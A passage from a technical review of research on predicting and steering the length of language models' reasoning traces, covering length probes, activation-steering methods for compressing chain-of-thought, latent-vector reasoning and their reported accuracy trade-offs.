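A simple countdown takes the estimate made at the end of the prompt and subtracts one per token. The new probe's error was more than one token lower than the countdown's in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama on GSM8K, the probe's error was 36.6 tokens, compared with 44.0 for the countdown and 70.2 for a constant guess. The activations therefore gain information about length as the response proceeds. Probes of the same design trained on shuffled targets did little better than the constant guess, so the probe's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

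In two of the datasets, the model has to count up or down between 0 and a number no greater than 300, which fixes the length of the response exactly. On the countdown task, Llama's probe was off by 5.3 tokens on average at the end of the prompt, against 150.2 for a constant guess. It could do this by reading the number in the question. When tested on other datasets, probes trained on these counting tasks beat a constant guess in only 2 of 28 tests, both on the other counting task. Probes trained on natural-language questions beat it in 29 of 44. The natural-language probes must rely on something more general than a number in the prompt. That could be difficulty or how much of the solution remains to be written.

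The most suggestive result is that the estimate of the remaining length rises sharply when the model writes "Wait", which often marks the point where it starts to recheck what it has written. Merzouk and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B because the 7B and 8B models rarely make mistakes on GSM8K and so rarely retract anything. Across 55 occurrences of "Wait", the estimate rose by an average of 72.8 tokens in a single step, compared with a fall of 0.7 at matched positions in other responses. A good running estimate should rise at these points, because a model that has just found a mistake has more to write.

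A much cruder probe would behave the same way. In the training data, "Wait" usually comes before a long stretch of text, and the probe may have learned to add tokens to its estimate whenever that word appears, as Merzouk and colleagues point out. All 55 cases also come from responses on which the probe was unusually inaccurate. In one, the estimate jumped from 71 to 277 when 802 tokens remained. It would help to know whether the jump is larger when the text after "Wait" is longer, since a probe that adds a fixed number of tokens for the word would produce the same jump everywhere.

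Merzouk and colleagues then used the probe's weights to steer the model. Their probe reads all layers together, so they took the part of the weight vector that belongs to one layer, rescaled it to unit length, multiplied it by a strength between −12 and 12, and added it at that layer. At layer 24 of Llama, strengths from −8 to 8 changed the length of GSM8K responses smoothly, from 0.65 to 1.21 times normal. The average response was 227 tokens long without steering and ranged from 155 to 283 tokens across these strengths.

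The same method largely failed at layers 8 and 16. A strength of 4 should have lengthened the responses, but it shortened them at layer 8 and made 67% of them reach the token limit at layer 16. Merzouk and colleagues chose layer 24 after seeing these results, so it is the best case of three. They didn't test random directions or measure whether the steered answers were correct. They did measure the probability that the unsteered model assigned to the steered text. The typical probability per token fell from about 84% without steering to about 73% at its lowest within the chosen range, so the text stayed fairly ordinary, though it could still contain wrong arithmetic. The experiment shows that the direction can change length at one layer of one model without making the text very unusual.

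### Reading and shifting the position within a trace

In *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) took a related approach with models distilled from R1, predicting what fraction of its trace a model has completed. For token *j* in a trace of *N* tokens, the target is *p* = *j*/*N*. Using traces from 30 problems with five responses each, they fitted a vector θ whose dot product with the final-layer activations, θ · *h*, estimates *p*. A small neural network did no better. The raw estimates are noisy, but smoothed over time they rise fairly steadily and could drive a progress bar. They often drop when the model starts to check its answer by another method.

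Estimating a fraction requires information about both how much the model has written and how much remains. The amount already written is easy to find. *LARFT* (2026), a study of how models follow length instructions, reports that it is readable from layer 2 onwards. A probe that used only this count could estimate progress quite well if most traces had similar lengths, but it would do badly on unusually short or long ones. Eisenstadt and colleagues found low errors across traces of different lengths, which suggests that their probe uses more than a count.

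The extra information may come from the words in the trace. At the final layer, a model's activations largely determine the next token, and the words near the end of a trace differ from those near the start. A probe that detected that the model was about to write "Final Answer" could predict that the trace was almost over. Eisenstadt and colleagues found that particular words consistently raise or lower the estimate, which fits this explanation.

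To shorten traces they add α θ to the final-layer activations at each step. The estimated progress then becomes

θ · (*h* + αθ) = *p* + α‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖² is the squared length of θ. They call this overclocking. With α = 100, the distilled 32B model solved many more MATH500 problems within tight token limits. The table counts correct answers, with wrong answers in brackets, and includes a prompt that asks the model to be concise.

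| Method (32B model, MATH500) | 512-token limit | 1,024-token limit | 2,048-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 36 (2) | 154 (2) | 278 (2) |
| Concise prompt | 53 (6) | 211 (3) | 316 (5) |
| Steering | 100 (6) | 201 (12) | 284 (12) |
| Steering and concise prompt | 148 (12) | 256 (34) | 300 (37) |

The gain is large at 512 tokens, but even the highest limit is low for this model. Sheng and colleagues found that it averages about 3,000 tokens per trace on the same problems and gets 94% right when it can finish. Most of the unsteered model's failures here are traces that hit the limit before finishing, so these tests mainly reward speed. Eisenstadt and colleagues state that steering did not increase the error rate, which is true at 512 tokens. At 2,048 tokens, wrong answers rose from 2 of 280 to 12 of 296, and adding steering to the concise prompt reduced the number of correct answers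 by 16 overall. In the distilled 8B model, steering alone also reduced the number of correct answers from 112 to 102 at the highest limit.

Eisenstadt and colleagues read the shorter traces as evidence that progress is an active control signal in the model's computation. Their choice of layer makes this hard to accept. The model computes the logit of each token *k* as the product of the final activations with a fixed vector *u*ₖ for that token. Steering at this point changes the logit to

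*u*ₖ · (*h* + αθ) = *u*ₖ · *h* + α(*u*ₖ · θ)

The added term doesn't depend on *h*, so apart from any final rescaling of the activations, each token gets the same bonus or penalty at every step. Adding a fixed list of numbers to the logits, perhaps favouring "Final Answer" and discouraging "Wait", could produce the same traces. No later layer remains to use the altered progress estimate, so the experiment can't show that the model uses such an estimate.

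In *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models*, Rufail, Huang and colleagues describe a different sign of progress in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. When they project the activations onto a few dimensions with principal component analysis, the activations follow a path that completes one turn over the course of a reasoning chain. This path may not be an internal measure of progress, because principal component analysis can produce wave-like curves from any data that drift slowly over time.

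### Whether the model plans the length

The word "planning" can mean just that the activations at the start contain information about length, which Sheng and colleagues have shown for MATH. Usually it means that the model represents a length before it starts writing and later uses that representation to determine when to stop. A model without such a representation could stop when it has reached and checked an answer. Hard questions would still get longer traces, so a probe that detected hard questions would still predict length. Merzouk and colleagues avoid the word "plan" because their results don't show that the model uses the length estimate they can read from its activations.

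In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict trace length from activations on 12 tasks, from arithmetic puzzles to general knowledge. They used Qwen3-32B and a 7B model that they had trained on these tasks to make its reasoning as regular as possible. Even with a probe more flexible than a linear one, the activations at the start of the trace gave unreliable estimates of its length on most tasks.

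Two tasks were exceptions. In Parity, the model has to say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. It goes through the sequence item by item, so a longer sequence means a longer trace, and the probe needs only the length of the question. The other task, finding the largest sum obtainable from part of a list, works the same way. In a third puzzle, the model follows arrows between points to find out whether two points are connected. The early activations predicted trace length poorly there, because it depends on the path between the two points, which can't be determined until the model has followed it.

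In the same experiments, the model's activations contained little information about the answer early on. In Parity, a probe for the final answer stayed at chance until the 7B model had counted the last digit, with accuracy rising from 51% one digit earlier to 97% just after. If the model had worked out the solution in advance, the answer should have been readable much sooner. Xu and colleagues conclude that models plan only a step or two ahead and encode at best rough information about where their reasoning is headed.

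The results of Xu and colleagues count against the idea that models plan trace length precisely on every kind of task, but they don't quite contradict Sheng and colleagues. A rough sense of how hard a problem is is enough to predict trace length across the five difficulty levels of MATH, but it may be useless on a task whose problems are all about equally hard.

Repeated sampling supports the same conclusion. Ten responses to the same GSM8K question start from identical activations, but each response's length typically differed by 30 to 35 tokens from the length predicted from the other nine. The model's responses average 227 tokens. The starting activations therefore don't fix the exact length when tokens are sampled at random. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) similarly samples several continuations from one point in a partly written trace to see how much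 the remaining length can vary. None of this rules out a looser plan, such as "write a lot".

None of the steering experiments tests even the looser plan directly. Sheng and colleagues add their vector at every token, so it may lengthen the trace by affecting each decision about whether to stop, regardless of what the model represented at the start. If the start-of-thinking token carries a plan, changing the activations at that token alone should change the length of the trace. To test this, a researcher could take two questions of the same difficulty level, one with long traces and one with short, and copy the value along the length probe's direction from one to the other at that token only. If trace length followed the copied value, the model would be using something more specific than an estimate of the question's difficulty.

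## Compressing traces with pairs of wordy and concise solutions

Pairing a wordy solution with a concise one to the same problem varies the length while keeping the problem's difficulty fixed. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2025) built a steering vector from 50 such pairs. The vector shortened the traces of three reasoning models by 34% to 67%, with almost no reported change in accuracy. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, accuracy had fallen at every strength that shortened traces, so the two results need reconciling.

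### Building the vector

For their method, Activation-Steered Compression, Azizi and colleagues drew 50 random questions from the benchmark they wanted to test, either GSM8K or MATH500. The model they were steering wrote a wordy trace for each question in response to an ordinary step-by-step prompt. GPT-4o wrote a concise one, with instructions to use mathematical working and as little English as possible.

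The problem in the published example is to add −3x² + x − 4, −5x² + 3x − 8 and 5x² + 5x + 1. In the wordy 603-token trace, the model copies out the three polynomials, adds the coefficients in full sentences, and then repeats all the additions as a check before answering −3x² + 9x − 11. GPT-4o's solution takes 251 tokens, with one labelled line of arithmetic each for the quadratic, linear and constant terms, followed by the answer.

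The researchers then fed each question and solution through the model they wanted to steer and stored the residual-stream vector at the last token, in a single layer. For question *q*ᵢ with concise solution *s*ᵢ and wordy solution *l*ᵢ, the steering vector is

*v* = (1/50) Σᵢ [*h*(*q*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ) − *h*(*q*ᵢ, *l*ᵢ)]

While the model writes, they add γ*v* at the same layer for every token, where γ is the steering strength. Since *v* points from wordy to concise solutions, a positive γ shortens the trace. They set γ to 0.275 for the distilled 7B model, 0.46 for the distilled 8B model and 0.50 for QwQ-32B.

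The two solutions in a pair answer the same question, but they differ in author and notation as well as length. The vector might push the model towards GPT-4o's style, or towards symbols in place of sentences, and the traces might get shorter only as a result. The last tokens may also differ. In the polynomial example, the wordy trace ends with the end-of-thinking token and the concise one doesn't.

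In one example, steering shortened QwQ-32B's reasoning mostly by reducing the number of checks. The problem asks for the larger of two consecutive even numbers whose product is 288. Without steering, the model solved it with the quadratic formula, then multiplied 16 by 18 several times, factored the equation and listed the products of smaller even numbers, using 1,761 tokens. With steering, it used the same formula, checked the product once and tried factoring, using 788 tokens. It still wrote in full sentences and used "wait" and "Alternatively", although Azizi and colleagues describe the steered responses as free of such words. If the vector had mainly captured GPT-4o's notation, the steered trace should have looked more like GPT-4o's solutions.

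### Length and accuracy

The table gives the average number of tokens, then accuracy.

| Model and test | No steering | Steered | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 7B, MATH500 | 3,984; 88.8% | 1,543; 89.0% | 61% |
| Distilled 7B, GSM8K | 1,080; 88.6% | 536; 88.6% | 50% |
| Distilled 8B, MATH500 | 3,554; 89.2% | 2,353; 89.2% | 34% |
| Distilled 8B, GSM8K | 2,610; 89.1% | 850; 89.3% | 67% |
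| QwQ-32B, MATH500 | 4,508; 93.8% | 2,222; 94.2% | 51% |
| QwQ-32B, GSM8K | 1,530; 96.5% | 830; 96.4% | 46% |

These figures are more reliable than the paper's prose, which reports a 61% reduction for the 8B model when the results table gives that figure for the 7B model. The paper also reports that the 8B model ran 2.73 times as fast on MATH500, although its traces shortened only by a factor of 1.5.

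The largest change in accuracy is 0.4 points, or two problems out of 500, well within the sampling error of about 1.4 points.

A bigger worry is the accuracy without steering. Sheng and colleagues measured 92.2% for the same 7B model on MATH500, with an average trace of 3,393 tokens, whereas Azizi and colleagues got 88.8% from longer traces. One possible cause is their repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Mathematical working has to repeat the same numbers and symbols, and the penalty applies to more tokens as the trace grows. If it reduced accuracy most on the long, unsteered traces, it would have hidden some of the accuracy lost by shortening them. Repeating the comparison without the penalty would show whether it did.

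Steering's advantage over prompting also depends on the model. Chain of Draft, a prompt that asks for steps of no more than five words, cut the 7B model's MATH500 traces to 1,852 tokens at 88.2% accuracy, so steering saved only about 300 tokens more. In QwQ-32B, steering cut traces to 2,222 tokens, compared with 3,400 for the prompt. Azizi and colleagues didn't run a random-direction control.

The 50 questions used to build each vector come from the test benchmarks, and the paper does not mention excluding them from the test. If they were included, they would make up a tenth of MATH500. But the unsteered 7B model would already get about 44 of them right, so correcting the rest would raise its score by only about one point.

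Azizi and colleagues also swapped the vectors between benchmarks, which removes the overlap. The 7B model used 1,631 tokens and scored 88.8% on MATH500 when steered with the GSM8K vector, and it used 611 tokens and scored 88.4% on GSM8K when steered with the MATH500 vector. These results are nearly as good as the originals, so the overlap can't explain much. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.92.

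### Limiting the steering strength

When Azizi and colleagues raised the strength from 0 to 0.5 in the 7B model, length fell quickly at first with little loss of accuracy, but by 0.5 accuracy had dropped significantly. To choose a safe strength, they limit how far steering may change the model's next-token probabilities. They measure the change by the KL divergence between the probabilities without steering, *p*, and with steering, *p̃*:

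KL(*p* ‖ *p̃*) = Σₖ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *p̃*ₖ)

This is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same, and it becomes large when steering makes likely tokens unlikely. The budget ε is 0.001.

The derivation assumes that *v* has length 1. For a small strength, the logits change roughly in proportion to γ. Let *a* be the size of the logit change per unit of strength, so that the approximate change has size γ*a*. The later layers aren't linear, so the true change will differ from this. If *L* limits how quickly the model's sensitivity changes along *v*, the error is at most ½*L*γ². The KL divergence is never more than a quarter of the squared size of the logit change, which gives

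KL ≤ ¼(γ*a* + ½*L*γ²)² = ¼*a*²γ² + ¼*aL*γ³ + (1/16)*L*²γ⁴

Azizi and colleagues drop the last term, which is tiny for small strengths, and set the rest equal to ε. Writing *x* = *L*γ/*a* turns the equation into

*x*³ + *x*² = 4ε*L*²/*a*⁴

They solve it for *x*, convert back to a strength with γ = (*a*/*L*)*x*, and multiply by 1 − *x*/4 to correct for the dropped term. With *a* = *L* = 1 and ε = 0.001, the right-hand side is 0.004 and *x* is about 0.061. The maximum strength is 0.061 × (1 − 0.015), or about 0.060. Putting this strength into the full expression gives a KL divergence of at most 0.00097, just under ε.

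The limit is an estimate, because *a* and *L* vary from token to token. The researchers set *a* to its median over 50 calibration states, so about half of those states are more sensitive than the formula assumes. The derivation also considers steering only at the current token, but later layers also attend to earlier tokens that steering has altered.

Even if the limit on KL divergence held at every token, it would not keep the whole trace close to the original. If the chance of stopping is 1 in 2,000 at every token, doubling it halves the average length but gives a KL divergence of only 0.00015 per token. Divergences also add up over the trace, so 0.001 per token comes to 4 over 4,000 tokens. That makes a typical unsteered trace about 55 times (*e*⁴) less probable under steering.

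The formula is stricter than its budget because it limits the size of the whole logit change to less than 2√0.001, or about 0.063. The odds of ending the trace at any token can therefore rise by at most 9%. If the chance of ending were the same at every token, this would shorten the trace by about 9%, but the 7B model's MATH500 traces shrank by 61%. Either the logit changes were larger than the formula allows, or the shortening built up through many slightly altered word choices, such as whether to begin another check. Measuring the KL divergence at each token of the steered traces would help show which explanation is right.

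### Why ThinkEdit's experiments lost accuracy

Sun and colleagues tested the same distilled 8B model on GSM8K as Azizi and colleagues, but the unmodified model's traces averaged 597 tokens in their evaluation, compared with 2,610 in Azizi and colleagues'. The prompts probably account for much of this difference, because only Azizi and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning. Their steered traces averaged 850 tokens, still longer than the unmodified model's traces in Sun and colleagues' evaluation.

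The two studies arrive at similar trace lengths and accuracies. ThinkEdit lengthened the 8B model's traces to 928 tokens and raised accuracy to 89.4%, while Activation-Steered Compression shortened them to 850 tokens and kept accuracy at 89.3%. Both results would make sense if this model needs about 900 tokens on an average GSM8K problem, which would leave much to cut from a 2,600-token trace but nothing from a 600-token one. The match may be partly luck, since the prompts and sampling settings differed.

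The vectors also steer towards different kinds of short trace. Steering towards Sun and colleagues' very short traces may remove the arithmetic. GPT-4o's concise solutions keep the arithmetic, and steering towards them seems mainly to reduce rechecking. Omitting a third check is much less likely to change the answer than omitting the calculation.

Finally, Azizi and colleagues report their main results at strengths close to the point where accuracy starts to fall, whereas Sun and colleagues report a range of strengths. Stronger steering along the concise direction lowers accuracy too, so "lossless" applies only to moderate cuts to long traces.

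### Sampling shorter traces from the model itself

In *S3-CoT* (2026), Du, Zhao and colleagues avoided the difference in authorship by using only the target model. They added a request for long or short reasoning to each GSM8K question. They read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the style of a written trace can't affect the steering vector. The vector is the average activation for the long request minus the average for the short one.

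From the middle layers onwards, the long-minus-short differences are nearly parallel across questions, and Du and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared length direction. But every question comes with the same two instructions, so the differences could be parallel even if they mainly recorded the instructions' wording. Using several phrasings of each instruction would be a better test.

They then steered towards short reasoning in a block of 5 to 15 layers. Weak steering had little effect and strong steering made the model repeat itself, so they sampled traces at several strengths in between and kept those with correct answers. In a version that needs no answer key, they kept a question only if the model gave the same answer at every length. For the distilled 7B model, 5,655 of 6,838 samples passed this test, and 99.88% of those were correct. For Llama 3 8B, only 517 passed. The test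 probably favours easy questions, so the high accuracy doesn't show that steering leaves the model's reasoning intact.

Each model was then fine-tuned on its own filtered traces and no longer needed steering. Training started with traces almost as long as the originals and gradually added shorter ones. Training on only the shortest traces shortened responses further but substantially lowered accuracy. The table shows average response length and accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks for models trained on traces filtered with the answer key.

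| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (ordinary) | 673; 54.3% | 522; 55.4% |
| Llama 3 8B (ordinary) | 755; 37.5% | 564; 40.0% |
| Distilled 7B (reasoning) | 6,564; 81.9% | 5,487; 81.3% |
| Qwen3 4B (reasoning) | 9,762; 92.6% | 7,899; 91.0% |

The reasoning models' responses shrank by less than a fifth, and their accuracy still fell slightly. Most of Qwen3's drop in accuracy comes from AIME, where it gave five fewer correct answers out of 90, so the drop could be due to chance.

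A prompt asking for efficient reasoning lowered accuracy far more, from 93.3% to 84.3%, while cutting the distilled 7B model's GSM8K responses from 1,710 tokens to 512. Azizi and colleagues steered the same model to a similar length, 536 tokens, and got 88.6%. That equals their unsteered score but is well below the 93.3% that Du and colleagues measured without shortening, which is another reason to suspect that a weak baseline hid some of the accuracy lost to steering.

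### Rotating one activation vector per question

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, by Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), reports a much larger reduction. They studied two ordinary models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 25 tasks in arithmetic, logic, language and general knowledge. For each question, they let the model reason in writing and stored its activations at every token. They then gave it the same question with an instruction to answer directly, and replaced the activations at the last token of this prompt with each stored vector in turn. They sorted the vectors by whether the model then answered correctly.

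Let *c*⁺ be the average of the vectors that led to a correct answer and *c*⁻ the average of those that didn't. The direction for that question is

*d* = *c*⁺ − 0.5*c*⁻

They rotate the direct prompt's last activation vector until it points along *d*, without changing its length. If the vector were (3, 4), which has length 5, and *d* pointed along (1, 0), the result would be (5, 0). They do this once, before the model writes its first token.

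| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46%; 1 token | 52%; 1 token |
| Written reasoning | 69%; 197 tokens | 77%; 245 tokens |
| Direct answer after rotation | 85%; 19 tokens | 86%; 19 tokens |

The rotated models beat written reasoning with about a tenth of the tokens. But to build each direction, Mehrafarin and Konstas need the correct answer, a complete written chain, and a separate run for every token in that chain. The count of 19 tokens doesn't include any of this work.

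The direction may also contain the answer. On a true-or-false question, the vectors that lead to a correct answer make the model write the right word, and their average may mainly favour that word. Both models scored 100% on evaluating true-or-false expressions, using two or three tokens. One test would be to build a direction from the vectors that led to a particular wrong answer. If rotating towards it produced that answer equally reliably, the direction would contain an answer rather than a way of solving the problem.

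Arithmetic is better evidence that the models still compute something. On GSM8K, Llama's accuracy rose from 9% to 86%, and it wrote 39 tokens on average. In one problem, Ali has $21 and receives half of Leila's $100. The direct answer was 121, but after the rotation the model wrote that it should add $21 and $50, and got $71. It did the addition in the text, but it might have worked out the $50 internally, or the direction might have carried that number over from the written chain.

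Mehrafarin and Konstas also averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, but this gave no overall gain, with accuracy at 46% for Llama and 50% for Qwen. The average helped on GSM8K, where Llama reached 32% and Qwen rose from 20% to 44%, perhaps because it led the models to write out steps despite the instruction. Using a separate model to predict each question's direction from the direct prompt gave no improvement either. So short, accurate answers are possible for most of these questions, but nobody has shown how to get them this way without writing the long chain first.

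### Replacing written steps with vectors

Other researchers train models to do part of their reasoning in vectors that never become text. In CoLaR, the method of Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Think Silently, Think Fast*, one vector stands for several consecutive tokens. A model normally receives each token as an embedding, a vector that represents it at the input. CoLaR merges *c* embeddings into one:

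*e* = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*_c) / √*c*

Dividing by √*c* keeps the values in their usual range. If two unrelated values each have a variance of 1, their sum has a variance of 2. Dividing the sum by √2 brings the variance back to 1, while averaging the values would reduce it to ½.

Tan and colleagues train the model to predict the next merged vector, which then becomes its next input. In one example, 7 spoons cost $21 and the question is how much 5 would cost. With *c* = 2, the model produced seven vectors, and the tokens closest to them spelled out 21/7 = 3 and 5 × 3 = 15. With *c* = 5, it produced only three vectors.

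A 1-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 53.6% on four sets of grade-school problems when it reasoned in writing, using 21.4 tokens. With *c* = 2 it scored 48.8% with 10.0 vectors, and with *c* = 5 it scored 41.7% with 4.6. Accuracy fell more on harder problems. On MATH, a distilled 1.5B model's score fell from 23.5% to 8.9%, and reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, raised it only to 14.3%. An 8B model lost much less. After reinforcement learning, it scored 52.4% on MATH500 with about 18 vectors, compared with 54.6% for written reasoning with 168 tokens.

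Each vector requires a pass through the model, just as a token does, so using fewer of them saves computing time. But ten vectors can represent more reasoning than ten tokens, because each vector can carry information from several steps of text. The visible trace no longer shows how much the model has worked out, and a reader can't check the steps.

Merging also discards detail. Addition ignores order, so if each number is one token, merging the three tokens of "21/7" gives the same vector as merging those of "7/21". The model may be able to infer which was meant from the surrounding context.

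Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Latent Thinking*, argue that only some parts of a trace can tolerate this loss. A small decoder drafts the next few steps, and a learned gate accepts the longest stretch that it rates as reliable. A compressor, which does record word order, then turns that stretch into a single vector. If the gate accepts nothing, the model continues in ordinary text. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the method cut written reasoning by 58.4% and lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. It reduces computation by less than it reduces text, because the small decoder still drafts the steps that the main model skips.

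Xie and colleagues also tested compressing arbitrary stretches of text, using Qwen3-4B on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. Accuracy fell from 54.7% to 17.3%, but only to 51.8% when they used the same compressor and left the numbers as text. The model may still take a sensible next step after a slightly inaccurate vector for a connecting phrase, but a small error in the vector for 4,731 can make every later calculation wrong.

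## Shortening traces by suppressing reflection and doubt

Azizi and colleagues' vectors, built from wordy and concise solutions, seemed to shorten traces mainly by reducing repeated checks. Other methods directly target these checks, along with changes of approach and expressions of doubt, which together take up much of a long trace. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, collected traces from three 32B models on questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. In 84% to 89% of the traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but did so 4.7 to 8.6 times on average, depending on the model.

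In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) measured how often such checks change the answer. In 1,000 traces by Qwen3-1.7B on harder MATH problems, Vitenko made the model give an answer just before each expression of doubt and again up to four paragraphs later. The answer went from wrong to right in 1.8% of cases and seems to have gone from right to wrong in about 1.3%. It stayed right in 41% and was wrong both times in most of the rest.

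Even at this low rate, repairs add up over a long trace. On a set of mostly grade-school questions, the same model wrote nearly 30 paragraphs of doubt per trace. If 1.8% of those led to a repair, there would be about one repair for every two traces.

### A useful check and a redundant one

One of Vitenko's traces is for a 2025 AIME problem about a triangle. Points D and E lie 4 and 20 units from one corner along one side, and F and G lie 13 and 65 units from the same corner along another. The problem gives the area of the quadrilateral DEGF as 288. The model chose coordinates and got an area of 624, which is ½ × 20 × 65 − ½ × 4 × 13. That would be correct if the two sides met at a right angle, so the model probably assumed they did.

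The model began its next paragraph with "But" and wrote that the area should be 288. It began the one after that with "Wait" and raised the possibility that the coordinates or the area formula was wrong. It then reached the correct final answer, 588, which equals the area of the whole triangle. Two of the triangle's sides are 28 and 91 units long, so if the angle between them had been a right angle, the area would have been ½ × 28 × 91 = 1,274. Steering the model to keep calculating at "But" could easily have led it to that answer.

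On a problem about the area of an ellipse, the same model found the right answer, 15π, and then checked it repeatedly. The response contained 13 paragraphs of doubt and took 3,682 tokens. When Vitenko steered the model away from doubt, it made one geometric check and gave the same answer in 2,603 tokens. A method that makes "Wait" less likely everywhere will save tokens on the ellipse problem but risks a wrong answer on the triangle problem.

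### Steering away from labelled steps

SEAL, a method by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), splits traces into steps at the paragraph breaks and labels each step. Execution steps carry out the solution, reflection steps check it, and transition steps change the approach. The steering vector is a difference in means:

*v* = mean(execution) − mean(reflection and transition)

During generation, SEAL adds a multiple of *v* at each paragraph break, where the model is about to begin another step. Both groups used to compute *v* come from the model's own traces, so *v* cannot reflect a difference in authorship. It may still reflect position in the trace, because a model usually has to write some of a solution before it can check it.

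Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering*, found that stronger steering along a single direction shortens traces further at first, but the benefit soon levels off and then reverses. They attribute this to noise in the vector. Suppose the useful part of a vector has length 1, and each of 3,000 other entries is off by about 0.02 because the vector is computed from averages over a limited number of examples. Together the errors have a length of 0.02 × √3,000, or about 1.1, which is more than the useful part, and doubling the steering strength doubles both.

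Their remedy, Manifold Steering, uses principal component analysis to find the few directions along which the model's activations vary most. If the columns of *U* are these directions, at right angles to each other and each of length 1, the projected vector is

*v*′ = *UU*ᵀ*v*

The projection keeps the part of *v* that lies in the chosen subspace and discards the rest. In the example, a ten-dimensional subspace that contained the useful direction would leave errors in only nine other directions, with a total length of 0.02 × √9 = 0.06. Huang and colleagues report cutting tokens by up to 71% in models distilled from R1, while accuracy held steady or improved on several mathematics benchmarks. The projection can't separate reflection from anything else that varies strongly, such as the style of the text, and it would discard a real signal that varied only a little.

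### Learning a different shift for each state

SEAL moves every state by the same vector, so the average of the steered states matches the average of the target states, but individual steered states may not match any target state. Suppose activations had one entry, with reflection states at 0 and 4 and execution states at 5 and 7. The averages are 2 and 6, so SEAL adds 4 to both reflection states, which moves them to 4 and 8. Adding 5 to the first and 3 to the second would move them to 5 and 7.

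FlowSteer, the method of Li, Bergner and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching*, trains a small network to make shifts of this sort. The researchers pair each reflection or transition state *x*₀ with a nearby execution state *x*₁ and take points on the straight line between them:

*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*x*₀ + *t x*₁, for *t* between 0 and 1

The network learns to predict the velocity *x*₁ − *x*₀ from *x*ₜ and *t*. Many lines pass near any given point, so it learns an average velocity there. To steer, FlowSteer starts from the model's current state and follows the predicted velocities from *t* = 0 to *t* = 1. The path can curve, and its end point depends on where it started.

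Training failed at first because a few activation entries are far larger than the rest. Li and colleagues rescaled each entry by its median and interquartile range and used a loss that gives less weight to large errors. When either change was left out, the steered 1.5B model scored below 2% on MATH500. Many paired states also lie close together, so the network learned very small velocities in some regions, and states there hardly moved. To correct this, the researchers added a push towards the region where execution states are common and away from the region where reflection and transition states are common.

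Li and colleagues compared FlowSteer with SEAL at the same layer and paragraph breaks. Each cell gives average accuracy, then average tokens, over four mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark.

| Model | No steering | SEAL | FlowSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B | 44.2%; 6,936 | 56.5%; 5,341 | 58.0%; 5,083 |
| Distilled 7B | 68.5%; 5,327 | 73.1%; 4,605 | 74.5%; 4,181 |
| QwQ-32B | 81.4%; 5,446 | 82.4%; 5,072 | 87.1%; 4,922 |

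SEAL saved 7% to 23% of tokens and FlowSteer 10% to 27%, and both raised accuracy in every model. Much of the rise probably comes from fewer answers reaching the token limit, which was 15,000 on AIME and 10,000 elsewhere. On MATH500, the unsteered 1.5B model got 66.6% right, with an average of 4,785 tokens over all its answers and 2,390 over the correct ones. Its wrong answers must have averaged about 9,560 tokens, so most of them ran up to or close to the limit. Steering helps such a model finish within the limit, which is useful but doesn't show that it reasons better.

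Vitenko's tests of SEAL support this explanation. They used a limit of 32,768 tokens and 400 MATH problems on which unsteered Qwen3-1.7B scored 91.4%. At its default strength, SEAL saved 16.4% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 1.06 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 2.38 to a gain of 0.25. At a tuned strength, it saved 18.6% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 1.75 points. The tests also used a different model, so the limit may not be the whole explanation.

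FlowSteer's advantage over SEAL is also less certain than it looks from the averages. In QwQ-32B, the whole advantage comes from five more correct answers on AIME and three more on another competition, in a single run, and FlowSteer did worse than SEAL on MATH500. Li and colleagues also report each method's results at the best of several strengths. In the 1.5B model, the learned shift without the added push averaged about 52%, below SEAL's 56.5%. The push uses only the average and spread of each group of states, so a much simpler method that depends on the current state might do as well as the network. The network also takes time to run, and with QwQ-32B, FlowSteer took 3% longer per answer than SEAL even though it wrote 3% fewer tokens.

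### Editing a description of the model's state

Vitenko's method, VERS, gets its direction by editing text. It uses a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models trained together so that one describes an activation vector in words and the other reconstructs the vector from the description. Vitenko trained a pair for Qwen3-1.7B and applied it at 35 points in the triangle trace, each just before a paragraph that began with an expression of doubt.

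Each description ends with a prediction of the text to come. At the paragraph break before "Wait", the prediction included "Or perhaps I made a miscalculation?" Vitenko replaced the prediction with one that led to "Therefore, the total is calculated as follows." The second model then turned both versions of the description into vectors:

δᵢ = vector(edited description *i*) − vector(original description *i*)

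Vitenko scaled each δᵢ to length 1, averaged them, and scaled the result to length 1 again to get a direction *N*. At each paragraph break after the first 256 tokens, the steered state is

*h*′ = *h* + α‖*h*‖*N*

In the main experiments α is 1, so the added vector is as long as the state. If the two were at right angles, the state would turn by 45 degrees and become 41% longer. That is a large change, though paragraph breaks make up only about 3% to 5% of tokens.

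| Test (Qwen3-1.7B) | Accuracy without steering | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, all 1,319 test questions | 90.3% | 45.8% | −0.82 points (−1.42 to −0.21) |
| MATH500 | 91.2% | 31.3% | −3.05 points (−4.40 to −1.70) |
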